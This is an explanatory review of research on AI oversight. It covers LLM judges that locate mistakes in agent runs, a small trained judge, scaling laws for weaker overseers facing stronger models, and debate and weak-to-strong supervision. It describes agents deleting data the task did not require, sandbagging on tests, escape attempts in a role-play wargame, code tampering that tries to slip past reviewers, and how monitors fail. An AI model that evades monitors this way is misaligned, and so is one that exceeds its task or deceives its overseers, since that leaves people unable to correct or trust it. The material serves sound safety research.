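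Among runs with a mistake, the software runs average 28 steps and the terminal runs 35, and the longest has 200. Where the two annotators disagreed about the first mistake, a third decided, and the researchers discarded the few runs that remained in dispute. For at least the science runs, the annotators also saw suggestions from language models. They had instructions to check every step themselves, but seeing the same suggestions could still have made them agree more often.

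Six frontier models, all since overtaken by newer ones, then judged the runs. Each model read a run and gave either the number of the first wrong step or a code for "no mistake". The table shows how often the models found the exact step, how often they reported any mistake in flawed runs, and how often they did so in sound runs. The last figure, the false alarm rate, is calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

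| Judge | Software: exact step found | Flawed runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Terminal: exact step found | Flawed runs flagged | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 71% | 48% | 29.9% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 62% | 34% | 32.2% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 32% | 17% | 24.6% | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 82% | 55% | 32.3% | 98% | 79% |
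| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 66% | 39% | 27.7% | 92% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 74% | 54% | 22.7% | 84% | 62% |

On software runs, the judges had opposite biases. GPT-5.5 flagged most of the flawed runs but also more than half of the sound ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised few false alarms but passed two-thirds of the flawed runs. Those missed runs explain much of Opus's very low score for locating mistakes, since it couldn't locate a mistake in a run it had passed. When it did flag a flawed run, it named the right step about 23% of the time, not far below GPT-5.5's 27%.

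The judges that Rahman and colleagues tested were poor at both detecting flawed runs and locating the mistakes in them. Their balanced accuracy for detection was between 59% and 71% on terminal runs and between 57% and 64% on software runs, where 50% is chance. Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a flawed run is much easier than locating the mistake, especially on terminal tasks, where the judges' F1 scores for detection were between 82% and 88%. But three-quarters of the terminal runs contain a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would have an F1 score of 86%.

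Some of the false alarms may have pointed to real problems. TRAVERSE comes from a larger collection of 2,518 runs, of which 588 failed the task although annotators could not identify any single decisive mistake. If the benchmark's sound runs include some of these, a judge that flagged a problem in them would be marked wrong.

Mistakes were harder to locate in longer runs. The best judge located 63% of the first mistakes in the science runs, which are about a third as long as the others. Within each domain, the judges' answers were also furthest from the marked step in the longest runs. Chance explains part of this, because a random guess in a run of ten steps is more likely to be right than one in a run of thirty, and can't miss by as much. But it accounts for only a few points of the difference between 63% and 27%.

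The labels also show that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs after making their first mistake. According to a language model that read their later reasoning, agents never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of runs, and they caught it only about one time in seven when nothing was visibly broken.

Noticing the mistake made little difference to whether agents solved the task. In software runs, they solved it 76% of the time whether they had noticed or not. In terminal runs, they solved it 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two domains to feedback, since a failing test can lead a software agent to a fix even if it never works out what it did wrong. Agents may be more likely to notice mistakes that are hard to undo, so these figures don't prove that noticing is useless.

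### Comparing the judges with the agents

Claude Opus 4.6 solves 75.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, and 81.8% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0. As a judge, it found the first mistake in 7.2% of TRAVERSE's flawed software runs and 24.6% of the terminal ones. The best judges found it in 26.8% and 32.3%. Comparing these scores doesn't show that models are much better at doing this work than at criticising it.

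The tasks are different because TRAVERSE's software runs also come from other versions of SWE-bench, and the location score covers only runs in which an agent went wrong. Those runs probably contain a larger share of hard tasks, which Opus might also have failed.

The scales are different too. A random guess among 30 steps is right about 3% of the time, so 26.8% is roughly eight times chance. The scoring is also strict, because a judge that names step 13 gets no credit if the annotators marked step 12, whereas an agent can fix a bug in any way that passes the tests. If answers within three steps count, GPT-5.5's score on software runs rises from 21.9% to 48.7%, but a random guess would then be right as much as 23% of the time. A score of 100% isn't realistic, because two careful people don't always mark the same step.

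Random guessing may be too weak a baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the first step or always naming the last was a strong strategy on each benchmark it examined. Rahman and colleagues say that no fixed guess works on TRAVERSE, because the first mistakes in its runs are spread over many positions.

A fair comparison would have the same models attempt a set of tasks and then judge other agents' runs on those tasks. It would also need to measure both abilities in the same unit. For example, researchers could restart an agent just before the step the judge identified as the mistake, give it the judge's criticism, and count how many more tasks it solved. They could then compare that number with how many tasks the judge solved itself.

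None of TRAVERSE, AgentRx and Who&When includes such a test. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) comes somewhat closer because it compares models' task scores with how well they judge their own attempts. Models with higher scores were better at judging whether the outcome was right (correlation 0.63) but worse when they judged by checking the process (−0.53). A correlation can't show which ability is greater, and the models judged only their own work.

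### Restarting the agent to test the labels

If the marked step is where a run went wrong, the agent's chance of success should fall there. Shen, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (October 2026), using 47 failed runs by an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They restored the exact state of the computer at many points in each run, let the agent continue repeatedly from each point, and counted how often it succeeded. This took an average of 331 continuations per run.

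In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the code, though nothing had visibly broken yet. Of the 32 continuations started before that step, 9 succeeded, while none of those started after it did.

Four judges, including GPT-6 Astra, then followed TRAVERSE's instructions to mark the first mistake in the same runs. The researchers measured the chance of success before and after 95 of the marked steps, and it didn't fall at 64 of them. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. The two GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. A human annotator reported a mistake in only 1 of those 10 runs, but the chance of success also didn't fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from that person's labels.

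These measurements are noisy. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, a real fall in the chance of success from 40% to 30% would show up as no fall about a third of the time. In simulations, the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over many steps, so it may have been wrong to ask for a single step.

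TRAVERSE's definition probably also contributes to the mismatch. It excludes steps in which the agent only reads something, yet 81% of the steps with the largest fall were reads. Shen, Tang and colleagues suggest that such a step often matters because of the interpretation the agent adopts there, which shows only later, when it edits the code. A judge that follows the instructions would tend to mark the edit rather than the read.

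The researchers also calculated what would happen if a controller abandoned each run at a chosen step and started the task again. Restarting at the best measured point raised the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The comparison favors the measured points because it assumes that a controller using them would never abandon a run that was going to succeed. But the judges' false alarms would still do harm, because a controller that acted on the GPT-6 judges' labels would discard most of the agent's good work.

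This method also gives a measurable version of AgentRx's unrecoverable step. Shen, Tang and colleagues define the point of no return as the first step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point. This step typically came six steps after the largest fall in the chance of success. It depends on the agent, unlike an annotator's label, because a stronger agent might have recovered.

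Another way to know which step caused a failure is to introduce the error deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. However, inserted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make.

### Scout, a small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model is small enough to run on every step of every run without much compute.

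The training data consisted of 1,904 software and terminal runs in which every step was labeled correct or incorrect. The labels came without reasons, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the runs and labels and had it write an analysis of each step. They kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched all the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses. It then wrote its own, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ones whose verdicts agreed with the labels.

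To score a judge's verdicts on the steps of a run, Rahman and colleagues multiplied the share of correct steps it approved by the share of wrong steps it caught. A judge that approves everything gets zero. Balanced accuracy over the steps would have been a poor reward because it gives such a judge 50%. If 3 of a run's 30 steps are wrong, a judge that approves 24 of the 27 correct steps and catches 2 of the 3 wrong ones gets 0.89 × 0.67, or 0.59. This product made up 70% of the reward for a flawed run, and the other 30% depended on whether Scout was right about the run as a whole.

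Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located the first mistake more accurately than much larger frontier models on 258 held-out runs, and that it had neither of the larger models' biases. They also report that the skill carried over to the science runs, a domain absent from its training, although only 38 of those runs contain a mistake.

They then used Scout to choose among several runs of the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the run that Scout rated most likely to be correct raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the success rate was 84.3%. Scout's gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on the science tasks, from 50.1% to 53.2%.

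The Terminal-Bench result is impressive, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini is about five tasks. Most of Scout's training runs were terminal runs. If they included other agents' attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, Scout may have learned which solutions work for those tasks. Choosing a run also requires only an overall verdict on each one, so this test doesn't measure how well Scout locates mistakes.

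On SWE-bench Verified, an older general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did just as well without being trained as a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to choose among what seems to be the same set of candidate runs, and its choices succeeded 78.2% of the time. Whole-number scores produced ties in 27% of their comparisons on Terminal-Bench. They avoided these ties by averaging 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They also repeated each comparison and scored several criteria separately. Random choices would have succeeded 76.1% of the time and perfect choices 84.4%, so both methods captured only about a quarter of the possible gain.

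### Training overseers for the job

If a 4-billion-parameter model can locate mistakes better than frontier models, this ability doesn't simply come with general capability. That is encouraging for oversight, because an overseer may not need to match the agent at the task, and developers could improve overseers without waiting for better general models. *To Mix or To Merge* offers some related evidence, because the model trained to use tools over many turns was clearly better at checking the process than models trained on other single domains.

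But part of what Scout learned may be the annotators' conventions. The frontier judges received a one-paragraph definition of an error, while Scout was trained on tens of thousands of labelled steps. From those it could learn how serious a flaw had to be before annotators marked it, and which of several doubtful steps they tended to choose. This would raise its score without improving its understanding of why runs fail. To check for this, researchers could give the frontier judges a few dozen labelled runs as examples, or test whether the agent's chance of success falls at the steps Scout marks.

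A better search procedure can also outperform a trained model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an earlier fault locator, as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2,500 labelled failures. On Who&When, FALAT's search found the exact step more often than AgenTracer, by 8.7 points on the shorter runs and 5.2 on the longer ones.

A more serious problem for safety is that a trained overseer learns to miss mistakes that were labelled as correct. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, such as deleting data that the task didn't require the agent to touch, and 54% of these steps were labelled as correct. An overseer that matched such labels perfectly would approve more than half of the unsafe actions. Separate labels for harm would help, but people would still have to recognise the harm to label it.

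*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, proposes training an overseer model without human labels, using a very large number of experiments on the AI system it is meant to oversee. Each experiment is a short program. For example, to test whether a system sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse when it thinks it is being tested, a program could give it the same tasks with and without the heading "safety eval" and compare the quality of its answers. The overseer would first learn to predict the results, then practise on harder questions whose answers a program can check, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language.

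Steinhardt argues that such training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running the program always gives the true result. That is true of the program's output, but a person still has to decide whether the output answers the question. In the sandbagging example, another language model grades the answers, so a bias in that grader could look like sandbagging. The proposal also concerns how a system tends to behave, whereas TRAVERSE tests whether a model can find what went wrong in one particular run. An overseer trained this way might learn that an agent often declares success too early and still have to read the run to find out whether it did so this time.

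## Scaling laws for a weaker overseer and a stronger system

In Li's study of code review, GPT-6 Sol tended to accept more wrong patches from more capable agents. A developer who plans to supervise future systems needs to know how quickly a judge gets worse as the system it oversees gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They point out that other dangerous technologies have numerical safety standards. The United States, for example, requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 flight hours, but nobody had a comparable figure for AI oversight.

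### Two scores for every model

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called the Houdini, that tries to get past it. One side wins each game. The researchers had up to 14 language models play both roles against one another, which gives up to 196 win rates.

They then summarised the table with Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Each model gets one score as an overseer and another as an opponent, because a model may be better at one role than the other. If the overseer's score is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

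1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal scores, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and its chance of winning is 1/11, or about 9%. The chance is 24% at 200 points behind and 1% at 800. A program finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every score leaves the chances of winning the same.

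Summarizing 196 win rates with 28 scores loses some information. The scores can't represent an overseer that does well against one opponent and badly against another with the same score. One example would be a model that is lenient toward wrong answers from its own family, a pattern Lu and colleagues found.

### General ability and ability at the game

To predict how future models will do, Engels and colleagues relate these game scores to general ability. They measure general ability by the Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap there means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The weaker model would win about 9% of oversight games if the gap were 400 points on the game's own scale, but a 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena doesn't imply this.

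The two scales can differ a lot. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 models at chess. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models overall, scores 1315. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, scores 1459, which implies that it would take about 70% of the points against Fable. Some of this gap may come from effort, since Gemini 3.8 Flash used about five times as many tokens per move as Fable. But Gemini 3.7 Flash used only about 50% more tokens per move than Fable and also scored higher, at 1399.

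A model's ability at a task also doesn't determine how well it checks that task. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested small models as monitors of other models' reasoning. On a mathematics benchmark, Phi-3-Mini solved 21.4% of the problems and Llama-3.2-1B solved 20.5%. Phi's balanced accuracy at detecting errors the researchers had inserted was 86.5%, but Llama's was 40.0%, which is worse than guessing.

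Engels and colleagues expect the relation between a model's general ability and its game score to have three parts. Below some level of ability, g₁, the model can't play the game at all, so its score stays at a low plateau. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, the score rises linearly with slope α. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, so the score stays flat. For instance, if the low plateau is at 1000, g₁ is 1200, g₂ is 1400 and α is 2, a model with a general score of 1300 has a game score of 1200, and no model scores above 1400. They call this curve a "double ReLU" because it is the difference of two ReLUs, functions that are flat up to a point and then rise linearly.

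The test used a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can add enough to make the two moves total 5. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. The scores showed a low plateau, a rise, and a high plateau once models found the winning strategy, with some deviations among the weaker models.

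This reasonably supports the shape of the curve in a game where perfect play is known and can be programmed in a few lines of code. It doesn't show where the plateaus lie in an oversight game, or whether models can reach the upper one. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues therefore added a plateau only if a statistical criterion showed that it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

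### Four oversight games

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden adversary by talking and voting. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the two debaters are its opponents. In the code game, the opponent tampers with a program and the overseer reviews it for tampering. In the wargame, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it. A third model narrates the role-play and decides who won.

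The table shows how scores in each game changed with general ability. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. The last column gives the predicted success of nested oversight when the final opponent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's score | Opponent's score | Success at a general gap of 400 |
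|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Code game | Rises | Rises more steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages without running any such chains. They used the lines fitted to single games and whichever number of steps gave the best result.

Debate looks by far the safest partly because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Judges' accuracy stayed flat as debaters improved, but the debater arguing for the right answer improved too, so this is weak evidence about a judge facing a persuasive system with nobody to contradict it. On BoolQ, one of the four question sets, better judges were barely more accurate either.

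The code game has a different problem. An opponent loses if its altered program doesn't work as required, even if the overseer doesn't flag it. More capable opponents won more often because they produced working programs more often, but their working programs were no more likely to get past the overseer. So the steeper line for opponents mostly reflects programming ability, and doesn't show that deception improves faster than detection. The opponent also loses whenever the overseer flags its program, so an overseer that flagged everything would never lose, even though its false alarms would make it useless as a real reviewer.

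### Slopes and starting points

A game favours the overseer if the overseer starts with the higher score, its line is steep and the opponent's is shallow. Suppose an overseer is 400 points behind on the game's scale, and the next generation of both models gains 200 points of general ability. If the overseer's slope is 1.5 and the opponent's is 0.5, the overseer gains 300 points in the game and the opponent gains 100. This narrows the gap to 200 points and raises the overseer's chance of winning from 9% to 24%. If the slopes are reversed, the gap widens to 600 points and the overseer's chance of winning falls to 3%.

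The wargame has the lowest predicted success rate of the four games, even though its slopes favour the overseer, because the overseer starts too far behind. In the code game the overseer starts ahead, but the opponent's line is steeper and overtakes the overseer's.

If both sides keep improving, the slopes matter more than the starting points, because a steeper slope eventually overcomes any initial lead. A developer can also change the slopes by changing the protocol. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With the weakest judge, the collaborative procedure did 6.3% better than debate, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Debate therefore starts lower but has a steeper slope for the judge. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o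 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the crossover may not be general.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Nested oversight splits one large gap into several smaller ones. Suppose both slopes are 1, and the final opponent is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability but 300 points above it in the game. If the two had equal general ability, the opponent would be 200 points behind in the game, so the game would favour the overseer.

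If the overseer takes on the final opponent directly, it is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, each overseer faces an opponent only 250 points more able. Subtracting the 200-point advantage leaves it 50 points behind, with a 43% chance. Both steps have to succeed, so the chain succeeds 0.43 × 0.43, or 18%, of the time. In general, with n equal steps, the chance is

(1 + 10^((300 − 500 + 500/n)/400))^(−n).

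| Steps | General gap at each step | Overseer's position in the game | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | 33 ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | 75 ahead | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | 50 | 150 ahead | 70% | 3% |

Adding steps helps at first because it makes each one much easier. But however small the steps become, the overseer is never more than 200 points ahead, so its chance of success at each step can't exceed 76%. Past a certain point, an extra step makes the others only slightly easier and adds another chance of failure.

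The best number of steps depends on how much the game favours the overseer. If an equally able opponent would beat the overseer at least half the time, one step is always best when both slopes are 1. If the overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally able opponent and the gap in general ability is 500 points, its chance of success is 64% with one step, 78% with two, 79% with three and 78% with four. For games that favour the overseer very strongly, Engels and colleagues derive a rule of one step for every 174 points of the gap. In such games, making a step 174 points larger multiplies its chance of failure by about 2.7.

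A wider gap in general ability can make oversight easier if the gap in the game stays the same. In the example above, raising the general gap from 500 to 1000 while keeping the game gap at 300 lifts the best chance from 18% to 76%, with six steps. This doesn't mean that a stronger opponent makes oversight easier in a given game, because the comparison also changes the game. If a model 1000 points more able than the overseer is only 300 points ahead in the game, a model as able as the overseer must be 700 points behind, so the overseer has a much larger advantage at each step.

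The calculation also assumes that a model which has lost one game to its overseer can be trusted as the next overseer. But catching a bad action doesn't make the model well-behaved. The developer still has to find out why it misbehaved and retrain it, and the retraining could fail. Multiplying the chances of success at each step also assumes that the steps are independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, a chain would succeed more often than the formula predicts.

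Even a fairly high success rate may not be enough if developers have to repeat the oversight process for each new system. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating a half-life for control, assuming that any failure is permanent. If a developer oversees one new system a year and succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of no failures so far drops below half in the seventh year. At debate's success rate of 51.7%, that chance is close to half after the first year. A 99% chance of avoiding failure for ten years would require a success rate of about 99.9% each year.

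### Beyond the data

Every percentage for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation, because the models in these experiments had Arena scores between 1103 and 1377. The largest gap was 274 points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 83% of the time.

In the code game, even the strongest opponents did not win much more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Yet the fitted lines give nested oversight only a 10% chance of success at a gap of 400. That estimate may be right, but it is an extrapolation, and no overseer in the experiment did nearly that badly across a comparable gap.

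Engels and colleagues also assumed for this calculation that scores never level off, although their own curve has an upper plateau. The predictions are too optimistic if overseers reach their plateau first, and too pessimistic if opponents do. Where a fitted line sloped slightly downwards, they treated it as flat.

The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. Today's models reason at length before they answer, which could change the slope for either role. Arena scores are also a doubtful measure of general ability, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, because people may vote for an answer's style. A model could gain 50 points by writing more agreeably without becoming a better overseer.

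The wargame has the weakest connection to real oversight. Describing an escape in a role-play is much easier than carrying one out. The narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was also one of the models playing, and its judgment of a plan decided the game, so the scores partly measure what convinces that model.

### Rival formulas and predictors

Other researchers have proposed a formula in which the overseer's skill works differently. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to one exchange between three players. A detective knows who the mafioso is and says so, the mafioso denies it, and a villager decides whom to believe. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, their formula is

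logit(p) = v × (m − d),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is the villager's skill at detection.

In the Elo formula, a better overseer always wins more often. Here the villager's skill, v, multiplies the difference in skill between the detective and the mafioso. If the detective is better by one unit, raising v from 1 to 2 raises the villager's success rate from 73% to 88%. If the mafioso is better by one unit, the same change lowers it from 27% to 12%. A judge that responds more strongly to the arguments does worse when the dishonest side argues better. A villager with v = 0 votes at random and is right half the time, however skilled the mafioso is, whereas under the Elo formula a weak overseer's chance of winning can fall towards zero.

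Costa and Vicente fitted this formula to 14,000 games among ten models. On combinations of players left out of the fit, its squared error was 76.6% lower than that of always predicting 50%. That is a weak baseline, and beating it doesn't show that multiplying the villager's skill works better than adding it. But the formula seems more realistic for games in which the overseer must choose between two accounts.

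Their results also count against general ability as a predictor. Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model, was the best villager and voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6%, behind even Llama 3.1 8B. In the ordinary Mafia game, Engels and colleagues found that villagers improved steadily with general ability. The two games test different things, since villagers in the ordinary game have no informed detective and must work out who is lying from what other players say and do.

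*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports something similar for nine models acting as safety monitors. Their accuracy was 30 to 49 points below the best achievable, and more capable models did not come detectably closer (the rank correlation was 0.15). A 20-line program achieved the best achievable accuracy, and the same models nearly matched it once the researchers told them what to compare. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of capability, but the instructions made more difference than the choice of model. A scaling law based only on general ability does not account for the effect of instructions.

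A single score for general ability may also be the wrong measure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that a debater assigned the false side has to argue persuasively against what it knows, so its accuracy on the questions doesn't measure all the ability it needs. According to the paper, superhuman systems are likely to surpass people in many abilities at once, including reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Two systems with the same overall lead over an overseer could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to oversee. An overseer that can look up facts may cope with a system that knows more, but this won't help it much against one that reasons better.

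None of these studies reruns the four games with current models, so the slopes that Engels and colleagues measured are still untested on those models. In the meantime, a developer can measure the abilities that a particular protocol relies on. For debate, Elasky and colleagues propose testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

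## Experiments with weak judges and weak critics of stronger models

A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one by labelling the stronger model's training examples. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, some of which were wrong. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to give a performance ceiling for comparison.

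They measure success by how much of the gap between the small model and the ceiling the large model recovers. If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained on weak labels scores 75%, it has recovered half the gap. A large model that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would recover none of it.

When GPT-4 was trained on the weakest supervisor's labels, the median share of the performance gap recovered was about 25% across 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language. The researchers then changed the training objective to also reward GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. This raised the share to nearly 80%, so GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The paper's best-known result therefore depends on letting the stronger model's predictions override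 the supervisor's labels. This helps when the stronger model is usually right, but on some datasets the change made little difference or reduced performance.

Weak labels worked much less well for reward modelling, which is predicting which of several chatbot replies people will prefer. The large model usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This was the weakest result, but it may be the most relevant, because reward modelling is the closest of the paper's tasks to how developers supervise chatbots. In chess puzzles, the share recovered fell as the large model grew, and passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped.

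Burns and colleagues acknowledge that superhuman models may be harder to supervise than GPT-4 was in their experiments. Such models may be very good at predicting what people will say, and so may easily learn to copy a human supervisor's errors. GPT-4's training data also probably included versions of many of the tasks tested, whereas superhuman abilities may never appear in training data.

Later studies examine when weak supervision breaks down. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preferences that differ from those in training, where its title suggests that earlier gains may not hold. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with few examples, with noisy rewards, and with rewards the models derived without correct answers. Models whose training reward rose slowly learned something general, while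 those whose reward levelled off quickly had mostly memorised. A small Llama model failed in all three settings until the researchers gave it more text from the subject and worked examples of reasoning. This fits Burns and colleagues' explanation that weak supervision draws out an ability the stronger model already has.

### One adviser or two

In the other early study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger models' arguments about reading passages, mathematics, code, logic and images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. When the researchers randomly chose which answer the consultant argued for, judges reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy on every task.

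Comparing debate with consultancy favors debate when the consultant's side is chosen at random, because the consultant then argues for the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who believes everything it hears is right only 50% of the time. If the consultant instead argues for the answer it thinks is right, and is right 80% of the time, the same judge scores 80%. When Kenton and colleagues let the models choose their sides, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters also made judges more accurate, though by less than earlier studies had found.

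In their review of this work, Elasky and colleagues note that debate tends to help most when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't. Some of the benefit then comes from the debaters quoting the text, which doesn't show that the judge has become better at checking an answer.

More recent results depend heavily on the judge. In one comparison from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. The statistical evidence for both changes is borderline (p = 0.044 and 0.068). The paper also argues that researchers must record what judges believe before the debate, because a judge who already knew the answer will probably be right afterwards too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the weakest judge did better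 with advisers who worked through their disagreement than with debaters. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed series of steps than to choose between two sophisticated arguments.

### Five pairings of a strong model and a weaker judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate that doesn't require a model to defend a position it judges false. A strong model, the proposer, answers a question. Another copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model then reads the task, the answer and the exchange, and judges whether the answer is right. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

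The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver has to infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and a puzzle answer counts only if every cell is correct.

| Strong model and judge | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Critic's lead over the judge | Correct verdicts with real checking (consultancy, debate) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
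|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +19 | 99%, 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +16 | 88%, 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +12 | 100%, 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7%, 59.0% | −6 | 82%, 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2%, 52.0% | +1 | 67%, 53% | −0.2 |

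Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of five pairings. It made no clear difference in the other two, where the experiment would probably have missed a gain smaller than 3 to 5 points. In the most striking case, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but after a debate its verdicts on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right 91.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for accepting every answer.

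The improvement came mainly from fewer wrongful acceptances. The paper reports that these fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all answers. Its figures imply that, as a share of wrong answers, they fell from about 61% to 33% for the Qwen judge, from 49% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 70% to 47% for Claude Opus 4.5. All three judges accepted at least 95% of right answers either way, so t − f, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, rose from about 0.35 to 0.62 for the Qwen judge. These are large improvements, but a judge that accepts between a fifth and a half of wrong answers would still reward a lot of bad work in training.

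Part of the fall in wrongful acceptances is due to the choice of baseline, because judges are more inclined to accept an answer when they hear only from the proposer. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw an answer with no argument, it wrongly accepted the answer on 16.0% of all puzzles and wrongly rejected it on 21.0%. With the proposer's defence, the figures were 27.7% and 2.5%. With the answer and the critic's first message, they were 19.2% and 0.8%. Compared with no argument, the critic helped Opus mostly by stopping it from rejecting right answers. For the other two judges that benefited, the critic also reduced wrongful acceptances relative to no argument.

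### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. The table shows the critic's advantage as the difference in macro-F1 between the critic's verdicts and those of a judge that sees only the answer, calculated from the paper's error counts.

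In one programming problem, for example, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of nodes, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program accepted requests for 3 or 4. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs from the problem statement, found that they worked and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the program's minimum was wrong, the judge worked out the correct minimum itself, made up an input that nobody had mentioned, saw that the program gave a wrong result, and rejected it.

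In another problem, the critic correctly warned the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table of test results in which the program had a special rule for zero, but the program had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%, although working through three lines of code would have exposed the error.

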